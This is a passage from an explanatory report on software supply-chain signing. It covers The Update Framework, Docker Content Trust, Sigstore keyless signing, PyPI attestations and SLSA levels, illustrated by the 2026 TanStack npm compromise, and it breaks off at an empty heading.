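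The registry's key is also an attractive target. To sign uploads automatically, the registry has to keep the private key on an online server, where an intruder could use it. Even if the key is safe, an ordinary signature doesn't show whether a file is current. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a proposal for PyPI, describes how an attacker could send an updater an old, insecure version of a package with its genuine signature, or keep sending the same version so that the user never learns of an update.

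### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification designed to prevent such attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It divides the job of vouching for files among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where its keys should be |
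|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file that users can download | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version and digest of the current snapshot file | Online |

An offline key is one the operators keep off the registry's servers, for instance on a separate machine or in special hardware. A role's threshold is the number of signatures it needs. Every signed file also has a version number and an expiry date. The timestamp file expires soonest, and an automated process re-signs it at regular intervals, so its key has to be online. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that a separate timestamp role lets the snapshot key stay offline and reduces the size of the file users fetch most often.

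The targets role can delegate part of its authority. A marketplace could state in its targets file that only Mira's key may sign files whose path begins with city-weather/. If Dev signed a fake version, Tom's software would reject it even if Dev's key was valid. PGP's web of trust can't express this kind of rule.

When Tom installs city-weather from a marketplace that uses TUF, his software works through these steps:

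1. It starts from the root file that came with the software, then fetches each newer root file in turn until there are no more. It stops if the last one has expired.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature against the keys in the root file. It refuses a file that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it saw.
3. It fetches the snapshot file and checks the digest, signature and expiry date. It also checks that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
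4. It fetches the targets file, makes the same kind of checks, and follows any delegation to Mira's own file.
5. It downloads the skill and compares the size and digest with the ones in the signed file.

Suppose version 1.0 of city-weather has a security hole, Mira has fixed it in 1.1, and an attacker who runs a mirror wants Tom to install 1.0. This is a rollback attack. The signature on 1.0 is genuine, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. But to make 1.0 look current, he also has to send the old timestamp and snapshot files. If Tom's software has already received timestamp version 60, it rejects version 45. If Tom has never used the marketplace before, his software has no earlier version to compare against, but it still rejects the old timestamp file because the file has expired.

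In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending Tom the files that were current the day before Mira released 1.1. No version number goes down, so the rollback check passes. Tom's software detects the attack and alerts him when the timestamp file expires, perhaps a day later. The attacker can still block the update after that, but he can't hide the problem from Tom. With a stolen timestamp key, he could prolong the freeze until the snapshot file expired, but he still couldn't add a file of his own without the targets keys.

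Signature thresholds protect against the theft of more important keys. Suppose three of the marketplace's staff, Lena, Omar and Ruth, each hold one root key offline, and version 1 of the root file requires signatures from any two of them. A thief who copies only Omar's key can't meet that threshold.

- **The thief tries to use it.** He writes a root file that makes his own key the targets key, and signs it with Omar's. Tom's software finds one valid signature where it needs two, and discards the file. Signing twice with Omar's key doesn't help, because the software counts each key once.
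- **The staff replace the key.** Lena and Ruth write version 2, with a new key for Omar, and both sign it. Tom's software requires two signatures from the keys in version 1 and two from the keys in version 2. Lena's and Ruth's keys are in both, so it accepts the file and stops recognising the stolen key.

Tom does nothing, and no outside authority is involved. But a computer switched off since before the change would still be on version 1. If the thief later stole Lena's key as well and controlled the server this computer contacted, he could send it a forged version 2. Once attackers hold enough root keys to meet the threshold, the specification advises operators to distribute new keys by another route and to assume that the attackers have taken over the affected machines.

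TUF does not examine the contents of the files it delivers, so if Mira turned malicious, it would reliably deliver her latest malicious version to Tom. It also depends on Tom's software getting the first root file from a trustworthy source.

### Python's unfinished plan

Kuppusamy and colleagues proposed TUF for PyPI in September 2013. Under their design, publishers would upload packages as before, and PyPI would sign the lists of files. This would protect users from a hostile mirror or a compromised delivery network, but not from an intruder on PyPI's own servers, where the signing keys would be. A companion proposal, PEP 480, would let publishers sign as well.

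The plan stalled in early 2019 for lack of money, and the Python Software Foundation later found funding. Stufft approved it more than six years after the first draft, but in July 2024 its developers said in EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024) that it had not yet reached production. They blamed the difficulty of fitting TUF into existing package managers, and were building a separate service to do most of the work. The proposal's official status is still "Accepted", meaning approved but not fully implemented.

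The design has also become weaker. In the Python forum's discussion of *PEP 458*, the developers listed changes that would have one shared online key sign everything except the root file, with no thresholds. TUF's specification rules out online keys for any role that users ultimately rely on for the files they install. An intruder on PyPI's servers could use the shared key to sign a list containing a malicious package. PyPI's administrators could still use the offline root keys to replace the stolen key afterwards.

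The strongest objection in the *PEP 458* thread was about priorities. A member of Python's security response team wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way that TUF would detect, while people uploaded malicious packages through ordinary accounts every day. The ClawHub attackers also used ordinary accounts, which supports his point. Kuppusamy and colleagues answer that break-ins at software repositories are common and that PyPI should prepare for one. Both points are reasonable, but it is hard to put a defence against an attack that nobody has yet seen on PyPI ahead of one against daily malicious uploads, which probably helps explain the delay.

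### Docker Content Trust

Docker put TUF into production in 2015 with Docker Content Trust, which was built on a TUF implementation called Notary. Publishers signed an image's tag, a label such as "latest" or "3.1.6" that they can later move to a different image. Users who turned on checking could download an image by its tag only if the publisher had signed that tag.

Few people used it. According to Docker (2025), fewer than 0.05 per cent of downloads from Docker Hub, or one in 2,000, relied on Content Trust. The company doesn't explain why, but its design offers several likely reasons:

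- **Checking was off by default.** Docker's documentation tells users to set an environment variable to switch it on. Anyone who had never heard of the feature downloaded images without any check.
- **Most images had no signature.** Schorlemmer and colleagues found signatures on only 1 per cent of the tags that publishers released in 2023. A user who switched checking on lost access by tag to nearly everything else, and publishers had little reason to sign for so few users.
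- **The signed version could be the older one.** A publisher could sign "latest" and then upload a newer, unsigned "latest". Users with checking on would keep getting the old image.
- **Keys were a burden.** Docker could not restore a lost root key, and the documentation warns that losing a key could force everyone who had used the publisher's signed tags to fix their own setup by hand.

Docker also had trouble replacing keys. On 8 August 2025 the oldest certificates for Docker Official Images, the company's curated collection, began to expire. Users' software kept using stored copies instead of fetching new ones, so downloads failed for people who had signature checking switched on. Docker's remedy was for them to switch it off. TUF's procedure for replacing root keys is meant to prevent this kind of breakage, but it only helps if the user's software carries it out.

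Docker (2026) says it is retiring the system because Notary's original code is no longer maintained and signing has moved to newer tools. It ran short trial outages in July and August 2026 and has set the final shutdown for 8 December 2026. Ordinary downloads will continue as before. As replacements, Docker recommends Notation, which uses conventional certificates, and Cosign, which is part of Sigstore. Both store signatures alongside the images. Docker cannot re-sign other publishers' images, so those publishers have to adopt one of the new tools themselves.

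### What made publishers sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues' figures for the four registries show how far apart they were:

| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% | 68.5% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, discouraged from 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 50.2% |
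| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 20.2% |

Docker Hub had a perfect score because its signing tool checked its own work and would not upload a faulty signature. The tool made signatures more reliable but did little to increase their number. On Hugging Face, publishers sign individual changes to a model's files, but the registry does not publish their public keys. The researchers could only record whether its website marked a signature as verified, so they don't know why four out of five failed. PyPI's own audit reported a lower share than 50.2 per cent, but it counted keys rather than signatures and covered only the last three years.

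The researchers compared signing rates in the six months before and after particular events to find out what changed publishers' behaviour. Signing on PyPI fell significantly after March 2018, when its administrators removed the parts of the website that encouraged signing. Signing on Docker Hub rose after September 2019, when Docker began to show more information about each tag. In the registries where the researchers tested for a change, signing rates did not change significantly after the break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019, which required more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, or after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used software.

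The evidence that registry policy affects signing varies in strength. Maven's lead is so large that it hardly needs a statistical test, although the study had no data from before the 2005 rule, so the comparison assumes that Java publishers otherwise behave like the rest. The link between Docker's 2019 update and signing is much weaker, because the update changed what the website displayed and did not ask anyone to sign. The same test found a small but statistically significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which is unlikely to have caused it. Some of the smaller effects may therefore be coincidence.

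Publishers who had signed once tended to continue. Outside Maven, a file was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier file from the same package had one. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the main obstacle. If so, a registry could gain a lot by helping publishers with their first signature. But the figure would be much the same if a small minority of publishers cared about signing and the rest did not. In that case, helping the rest to start would achieve less.

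## How does keyless signing work, and whom does it ask people to trust?

The usual cause of failed signatures on Maven Central was a key that had expired or that nobody could find. Keyless signing gives the publisher a key that lasts only minutes, so there is nothing to renew or lose. The publisher logs in to an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that ties the key to that account. The best-known keyless signing service is Sigstore, a free, open-source project that Red Hat started and the Linux Foundation now owns. npm, PyPI, Maven Central and RubyGems all use it. Keyless signing removes most of the work that PGP required, but people have to trust several organisations that PGP users did not have to trust.

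### Signing with a throwaway key

Suppose Mira signs city-weather with Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool. Sigstore's *Spec* for signing and verifying software sets out the steps:

1. **Login.** Cosign sends Mira to the login page of her identity provider, in this case Google. Once she has logged in, Google issues a token, a short signed message confirming that she controls mira@example.com. The token follows OpenID Connect, the standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons.
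2. **Key.** Cosign generates a key pair in the computer's memory.
3. **Certificate.** Cosign sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate for the key in the name of mira@example.com, valid for ten minutes. It also enters the certificate in a public log, and the log's signed receipt becomes part of the certificate.
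4. **Signature.** Cosign computes the archive's digest and signs it with the private key.
5. **Timestamp.** A timestamping service signs a statement of when it received a hash of the signature. Mira may skip this step and rely on Rekor's clock instead.
6. **Log entry.** Cosign sends the signature, certificate and digest to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, which returns a signed receipt.
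7. **Deletion.** Cosign discards the private key. Mira publishes the archive with a small file, called a bundle, that holds the signature, the certificate and the receipts.

According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key never reaches the disk. A thief who steals Mira's laptop the next day will not find a signing key on it, but he may find a browser still logged in to her Google account.

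As with Authenticode, the timestamp keeps Mira's signature valid after the certificate expires. If somebody signs a malicious archive from her account, that signature will also keep passing verification, even after she discovers it. Sigstore leaves each verifier to decide how to learn about bad signatures, for instance from a blocklist.

### What the verifier has to check

Tom's software needs the public keys of Sigstore's services, which it fetches through TUF, and it needs to know whose signature to expect. It then works through these checks and rejects the archive if any of them fails:

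1. It checks the signatures on the timestamp and the Rekor receipt, and takes the time of signing from them.
2. It checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the certificate was in date at that time.
3. It checks the certificate log's receipt, which is the log's promise that the certificate is public.
4. It compares the identity provider and the account in the certificate with the ones Tom expects.
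5. It checks that the Rekor entry has the same signature and certificate, and the digest of the archive Tom received.
6. It checks the signature on the archive with the public key in the certificate.

Suppose Tom's software skips step 4. The stranger behind city-weather1 opens a Google account, signs a malicious archive and offers it on a mirror as city-weather 1.1. Fulcio gives him a genuine certificate because he controls the account he logged in to, and Rekor records his signature. All the other checks pass, but Tom has learned only that somebody with a Google account signed the file.

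Sigstore's guide for end users tells them to decide in advance which Sigstore instance, identity provider and identity to accept. The instance matters because anyone can run a private copy of Sigstore whose certificate authority issues certificates in any name. In the guide's example, which verifies a Java package called ristretto, the user tells Cosign to accept only certificates that GitHub's build service obtained for workflows in the repository leplusorg/ristretto. If the pattern used to match the identity ended after "leplusorg" with no slash, it would also match an account called leplusorg2, which anyone could open.

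The identity of an automated build is also hard to pin. It includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag that started the build, and many projects create a new tag for each release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a rule that accepts only previously seen identities. Of 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, 75.8 per cent would have set off an alert at some point, although most changes were routine. Leaving out the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9 per cent.

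Tom, who found city-weather through a search, has the more basic problem of not knowing which account is Mira's. PyPI never had a list matching packages to PGP keys, and keyless signing needs a similar list matching packages to accounts.

### Trusted publishing, provenance and PyPI's attestations

Trusted publishing gives the registry such a list. PyPI introduced it in 2023, and according to EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), npm, crates.io (for Rust packages) and RubyGems have since followed. A publisher registers the source repository and the workflow that may release a package. A workflow is a script that a build service such as GitHub Actions runs on its own machines. At each release, the build service gives the running workflow a token that identifies it. The registry compares the token with the registration and, if they match, returns a short-lived upload credential.

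The publisher no longer has to store a password or a long-lived upload token, which attackers often steal. But the publisher also has to revoke any old tokens. In 2024, attackers released two malicious versions of ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, through the project's own workflow, then two more using an upload token that nobody had revoked.

Trusted publishing takes place between the build service and the registry, so it gives Tom nothing to verify. PEP 740, a proposal adopted by Python's developers, addresses this with attestations, which are signed statements about a file. To produce one, the workflow also logs in to Sigstore with its build-service token and signs the statement. According to PyPI's technical notes, the signer must match the package's registered trusted publisher. PyPI (2024) then makes the attestation public, so users can trace the file to a repository,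 workflow and commit (a recorded state of the source code). Projects that use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow produce attestations automatically.

npm's provenance, available since 2023, records similar facts, but the repository in it need not be one that the package's owners approved. Santos-Grueiro points out that an attacker with a stolen npm token could build a malicious version in a repository of his own and attach valid provenance from there. The user has to notice that the repository is the wrong one.

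The recorded commit is sometimes wrong too. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found release workflows that changed the source code, for instance to raise the version number, before publishing the package. The provenance recorded the commit that started the workflow, but the package was built from a later one.

A Sigstore signature also does not record where the file went after the build. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that if a publisher uploads one signed file to two registries, the signature is the same on both. A user cannot tell from the signature which registry supplied the copy.

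### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

Trusted publishing has grown quickly on PyPI. About 19,000 projects had registered for it by November 2024 (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024), and the number was above 50,000 in 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI (2025) reports that the share of files uploaded this way rose even as monthly uploads grew from 241,000 in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025.

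The two newest measurements of attestations differ mainly because they cover different packages. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, and found attestations or similar records for between 2.0 and 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found keyless-signed provenance on 51.4 per cent of popular npm packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly chosen ones, but included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one sample, fewer than one in seven of the random candidates met that requirement. Most packages on a registry are small or abandoned, and their owners have had no occasion to add attestations. A user who installs well-known, actively maintained npm packages will therefore find provenance on about half of them.

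Neither pip nor uv, a newer Python installer, checks attestations before installing a package, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Trail of Bits is building a way for pip to do so, but has not released it. In the meantime, Python's lock files, which record the exact packages a project uses, can also record who published them. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, a post by the Python developer Brett Cannon, argues that a developer reviewing changes to the lock file would notice if the publisher's identity suddenly disappeared, though this depends on someone reading the changes.

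npm's own client has a separate command for checking provenance. pnpm, an alternative client, goes further with a setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package, but users have to switch it on. Santos-Grueiro tried the setting on npm's 1,000 most-downloaded packages and found that 16 of them would no longer install. In 14 cases the cause was semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, without provenance, after newer versions had carried it. The study also replayed 41 malicious releases from 12 real attacks with stolen credentials. The setting flagged 17 of them, all in packages that already had provenance or attestations, and the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence of their own.

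An installer that required attestations would reject most of PyPI, and one that requires only consistency sometimes blocks security fixes. Both problems would shrink if more publishers released everything through a registered workflow. Attestations currently mostly help people who investigate a package, but they do little to stop an ordinary installation.

### What each trusted party could do

Tom's six checks depend on organisations he has probably never dealt with. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system. The table adds the build service, which can alter a file before anybody signs it.

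| Party | What an attacker in control of it could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's own account | Sign anything that users accept from her | Two-factor login; Mira may notice a log entry she did not make |
| Identity provider | Sign as any of its users | The certificates are public, but each user has to notice |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anyone's name, at any provider | The certificates are public; the holders of Sigstore's root keys can withdraw trust in Fulcio |
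| Fulcio's certificate log | Hide certificates, block new ones, or show different lists to different people | Independent monitors that compare what they receive |
| Rekor | Alter the time of a signature so that an expired certificate seems valid, or deny that a signature exists | Monitors; a separate timestamping service |
| Build service | Change a file during the build and sign it under the project's real identity | Somebody rebuilds the file from source and compares |
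| Holders of Sigstore's root keys | Replace every Sigstore service with their own | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore's staff could not recover |

Five people from different companies and academic institutions hold the root keys, and any change to the top-level keys needs three of them. Tom's copy of Cosign included the starting keys, so he also relies on whoever supplied Cosign.

Some of these parties may be the same company. GitHub can host a project's source code, run its builds and act as its identity provider. GitHub also owns npm, and Microsoft owns GitHub. An intruder with enough control of GitHub could publish a malicious npm package with genuine provenance, and nothing in Sigstore's logs would look unusual.

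Rebuilding would expose a file that the build service had altered, but it is not yet reliable enough for routine use. Solarin and colleagues tried it on 34,005 packages, using only publicly available information. For npm packages with provenance, 72 per cent of the rebuilds ran to completion, and 73 per cent of those matched the published package, ignoring harmless differences such as those in documentation, so nearly half of the attempts produced no match. The mismatches the researchers examined had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool.

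### What the logs can detect

Sigstore's logs are meant to make misuse visible. Each one is a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left:

leaf = Hash(entry)
parent = Hash(left child, right child)

The operator regularly signs the final value, called the tree head. Anyone who has kept an old tree head can ask for proof that the current log extends it, and the operator can't supply that proof after changing or deleting an old entry. Proving that one entry is in the log takes only one hash for each level of the tree, or about 30 for a billion entries.

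Despite the tree head, an operator could keep two versions of the log, showing Tom one that contains a forged certificate for mira@example.com and Mira one that doesn't. To catch this, the people who watch the log have to compare tree heads. Tom's software usually doesn't check the tree. It accepts the signed receipt, which is only a promise to include the entry, because that lets it verify files without contacting the log.

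Suppose a thief gets into Mira's Google account at 2 a.m. and signs a malicious version 1.1 of her skill. He also has her marketplace password, so he uploads the new version, and Tom's agent installs it five minutes later. All six checks pass. The log now has an entry that Mira didn't make, and if she has set up a monitor, she'll find out when it next runs. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstructed attacks, half of the malicious releases were gone within 3.1 hours, so an alert that Mira reads at breakfast would often come too late to help.

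The logs give even less warning if the attacker publishes through the project's own workflow, because the entry looks like that of any other release. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

Sigstore expects signers to watch for unexpected uses of their own identities, and Fulcio's operators do not do this for them. Sigstore offers a free monitor that runs on GitHub, but according to the *Threat Model*, it finds only exact matches. That works for an email address but not for a workflow identity that changes with every tag. The *Security model* says that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

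### Why practitioners adopt it

For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies. Thirteen of the practitioners worked in organisations that used Sigstore. Of these, six had previously used no signing tool, three had used PGP, two had used Notary and two had used internal tools.

Participants were most often drawn to Sigstore by its convenience. Eight praised how easy it was to use, and one said it was "just one command to sign something". Four liked using account logins instead of keys. Standards and regulations also helped some participants persuade colleagues that signing was worth doing. Others had helped develop Sigstore before their companies adopted it.

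Six participants had trouble with the transparency log, mostly because it is public and could expose information about a company's internal software. Six complained about signature limits or delays, and six about documentation. The four non-users mainly gave organisational reasons, such as a policy against depending on outside software. Very few participants mentioned monitoring the logs. The researchers suggest that practitioners either don't do it yet or don't realise how much the system depends on it.

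The sample leans towards enthusiasts. The researchers recruited through one author's contacts among conference organisers and then through recommendations, and several participants had personal ties to the project. A follow-up survey of the Sigstore community received only seven usable responses after five months. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced users like and dislike, but they can't show how common each view is. They also don't cover the lone volunteers who publish much of the software on package registries.

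*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of a different kind, supports the complaints. It analysed about 3,900 GitHub discussions of problems with Sigstore and four similar systems. Many were about the command-line tools, configuring policies and verifying signatures. People now struggled less with keys than with telling the software whose signatures to accept, which is Tom's step 4.

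### Python gives up PGP for its own releases

Python's developers had signed their releases with PGP since at least 2001, and in 2022 they began adding Sigstore signatures. Two years later Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's security developer-in-residence, proposed in PEP 761 to stop signing with PGP, starting with Python 3.14. The steering council accepted the plan, and Python 3.14 came out in October 2025 without PGP signatures. Older versions keep theirs until support ends.

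Larson (2024), in *Python and Sigstore*, argued for Sigstore mainly because it would reduce volunteers' workload. A release manager has to protect a PGP key for at least seven years, but needs only a login to sign with Sigstore. The companies that provide those logins have professional teams to protect them, and Python's developers already relied on the same companies for their GitHub accounts. Larson also wanted build services to eventually sign the releases, so that a hijacked personal account could no longer produce a valid signature. At the time, Python's build processes for Windows and macOS did not allow this.

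Linux distributions, which check Python's source code before packaging it, raised practical objections. Brockmeier (2024), in *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles*, reports that Fedora's Python maintainer wanted a way to verify signatures offline and thought the Python tools for Sigstore depended on too many other packages. A Gentoo developer asked to keep PGP for one more release. Sigstore's Python tool gained offline verification within weeks of the first discussion, and Gentoo's packagers had Sigstore checks working three days after the draft proposal appeared. Debian would have had to change its packaging tools, although one of its developers admitted that Debian had never checked Python's PGP signatures.

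In *Insecure dev machines* (2024), one of the discussion threads among the article's readers, amarao objected that commercial gatekeepers were replacing a web of trust that volunteers had spent decades building. amarao warned that a company that seemed friendly now could later change its terms and shut out projects it disliked. farnz replied that any trusted group can turn bad, including a non-profit foundation, and that the real danger was depending on only one. Sigstore accepts several identity providers, and its operators can add more. Others observed that if a developer signs in to Sigstore with the GitHub account that also controls the source code, anyone who breaks into that account can change the code and sign the result.

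amarao's complaint fits the web of trust better than it fits Python's releases. Most people who checked those releases didn't follow chains of certifications. They took a few release managers' keys from a published list and pinned them. That worked reasonably well for a small, known group, and no company could sign in a release manager's place. Google or GitHub now could, though the forged certificate would show up in a public log. The case for Sigstore is much stronger on a registry such as PyPI, where nobody could pin every publisher's key by hand.

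### Changing the signature algorithm

A signature is only as secure as its algorithm, and an algorithm that is safe today may not stay safe. Sigstore's *Spec* lets the signer choose an algorithm from a list that the project maintains, but both Fulcio and the signature log have to accept the choice. Cosign usually uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, with the P-256 curve and the SHA-256 hash function.

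A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break ECDSA, and the United States has published standards for signatures that should withstand such an attack. By late 2025 Sigstore's developers had given identifiers to one of these, ML-DSA, but warned that it was experimental and not yet fully functional in Sigstore. ML-DSA's keys and signatures are much larger than ECDSA's, which makes the logs more expensive to run.

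Keyless signing makes part of the move to a new signing algorithm easy. Mira has no lasting key to replace, and a new version of Cosign could give her a different kind of throwaway key the next time she signs. It is harder to replace Sigstore's root keys and the keys of Fulcio, the two logs and the timestamping service. The identity providers, which sign their login tokens, would also have to switch algorithms, on their own schedules. Tom's software has to support the new algorithm before Mira uses it, or it will reject her skill.

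Old signatures need separate treatment because deleting a private key doesn't help if an attacker can compute it from the public key, and anyone can read Mira's public key in the log. He could then sign a malicious archive with her key, but he would also need evidence that the signature was made during the ten minutes in which her certificate was valid. That evidence comes from the signatures of Rekor or the timestamping service, so he would have to forge one of those as well, which he could do if they also used the broken algorithm.

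Before the old signature algorithm fails, Rekor's operators could sign the current tree head with a new one. That signature would cover every earlier entry, because the Merkle tree depends on the hash function and not on the signature algorithm. Tom's software would then have to request proof that Mira's entry is in that tree, since the receipt in her bundle would no longer be enough.

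## Does a valid signature show that software is safe?

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed this exact file. The signer may not be the publisher, and a genuine publisher may be malicious or may not know what the file contains. In May and June 2026, attackers released malicious versions of npm packages belonging to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, and to the software company Red Hat. These versions carried valid provenance from the package owners' build workflows.

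### What a signature proves

Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of their choice. The formal definition limits attackers to a realistic amount of computing time and allows them a negligible chance of success. If Mira's scheme is unforgeable and its hash function is sound, Tom can conclude from a successful check that somebody with the private key signed this archive.

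A signature made with Mira's private key could come from Mira, from a thief who copied the key, or from a program on her computer that used it without her knowledge. With keyless signing, the signature comes from whoever had a valid login token for the account when Fulcio issued the certificate.

### From "signed by Mira" to "safe"

Tom might reason that Mira signed city-weather, that he trusts Mira, and that the skill is therefore safe. This argument depends on five premises:

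| Premise | Evidence for it | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A holder of the key signed exactly these bytes | The signature | Malware with signatures copied from other programs, which verification catches |
| 2. The holder was Mira | The certificate, and how well she protects her keys and accounts | TanStack, Red Hat, stolen Windows certificates |
| 3. Mira knew what was in the archive | Source code review and a trustworthy build | SolarWinds |
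| 4. Mira meant no harm | Her record, and what other people know about her | xz, and Windows malware signed by shell companies |
| 5. The skill, and everything it relies on, does what she meant | Testing and review | Honest software with security holes |

The signature establishes premise 1, and the certificate gives some support to premise 2. Tom needs other evidence for the remaining three. He also needs to consider his own situation, because a skill that deletes old files may be harmless on one computer but do serious damage on another.

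A defender of signatures could reply that Tom doesn't need proof. If honest publishers sign more often than criminals do, a signature still improves his chances. Bayes' rule gives the size of the improvement:

odds of safety after seeing a signature = odds before × P(signed | safe) / P(signed | unsafe)

Suppose 12 per cent of a marketplace's skills are malicious, the share Koi found on ClawHub. The odds that a random skill is safe are then 88 to 12, or about 7 to 1. If publishers sign 90 per cent of the safe skills but only 30 per cent of the malicious ones, a signature triples the odds to 22 to 1. But if the marketplace makes signing compulsory, every skill has a signature, so the odds stay at 7 to 1. Compulsory signing still helps Tom because he can find out who signed, and what he learns about that person can change the odds much more.

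### The TanStack compromise

TanStack's release workflow used trusted publishing. On 11 May 2026, an attacker used the workflow's identity to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. According to TanStack's security advisory, listed in OSV as *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker published two versions of each package and never modified the publishing workflow.

Tanner Linsley wrote the project's own account of the attack, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. He gives these times in UTC:

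| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker copies the TanStack Router repository on GitHub and gives the copy an unrelated name |
| 11 May, 10:49 | The attacker proposes a change to the original repository, and an automated workflow runs the proposed code without a maintainer's approval |
| 11:29 | That workflow saves altered files to a cache that the release workflow also uses |
| 11:31 | The attacker empties the proposal and closes it, but the cache stays altered |
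| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated change, which starts a release, and another starts a minute later |
| 19:20 | The first set of malicious versions appears on npm |
| 19:26 | The second set appears |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack publicly and to npm |
| About 21:00 | The maintainers finish checking all 295 TanStack packages and begin marking the bad versions as deprecated |

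Both releases officially failed because the malicious code broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. By then the attacker's code had taken a login token from the build machine's memory and was uploading packages directly to npm. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky because an attacker who had kept them working might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The project had no alerts of its own. Linsley estimates that detection took about 20 minutes, although his timeline suggests 24 to 30.

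Removing the packages took longer. npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove nearly all of them. Linsley says this added hours during which people could still install the malicious versions.

The malware ran during installation and collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys from the machine. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code. According to the SLSA project, which publishes a widely used standard for software supply chains, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

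Half an hour was too slow for some victims. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malicious code first reached the company's build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first upload. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed had leaked, but missed one. Someone used it to copy all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. Its investigators found no changes to the software it delivers to users.

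The malware also reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that these employees had access to code repositories containing the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no sign of misuse but replaced the certificates. An attacker with those certificates could have signed malware as OpenAI, so the failure of premise 2 at TanStack nearly caused the same failure at a second publisher.

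### Why the provenance was valid

The attacker used TanStack's genuine login token to obtain a certificate from Sigstore. The resulting attestations correctly named GitHub's build machines, the TanStack/router repository, and the release workflow on the main branch. If Tom's installer had compared all of these with the expected values, it would have accepted the packages.

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA's *Build* track, the part of the standard that covers builds, has four levels:

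| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | The publisher supplies provenance, which may be unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

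Provenance is much harder to forge at Level 3 than at Level 2. At Level 2, forgery requires a deliberate attack, which may be easy according to the standard. At Level 3, it requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond the abilities of most adversaries.

The SLSA project disagrees with several reports that the TanStack packages carried valid Level 3 attestations, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) also described it as Level 2. GitHub says its own attestations reach Level 2 by default, and that a project has to build through a reusable workflow, a shared script that many projects call instead of writing their own, to reach Level 3.

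The SLSA project traces the attack to three weaknesses:

- An automated workflow ran a stranger's code with the repository's own privileges.
- The release workflow shared a cache with that workflow, so the stranger's altered files reached the release.
- Code running in the release could read the login token from the build machine's memory.

A Level 3 build service has to prevent the last two. It must stop one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, and keep build steps from reaching the service's signing secrets. The project concludes that a service meeting these rules would have blocked this attack. Its members have an interest in defending their own standard, but Linsley's account supports their conclusion. He writes that the attacker needed all three weaknesses, so removing any one would have stopped the attack.

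Level 3 also changes whom Tom has to trust. At Level 2 he relies on every developer who can influence the project's builds. At Level 3 he relies on the build service and, on GitHub, on whoever controls the shared workflow.

### What Level 3 would miss

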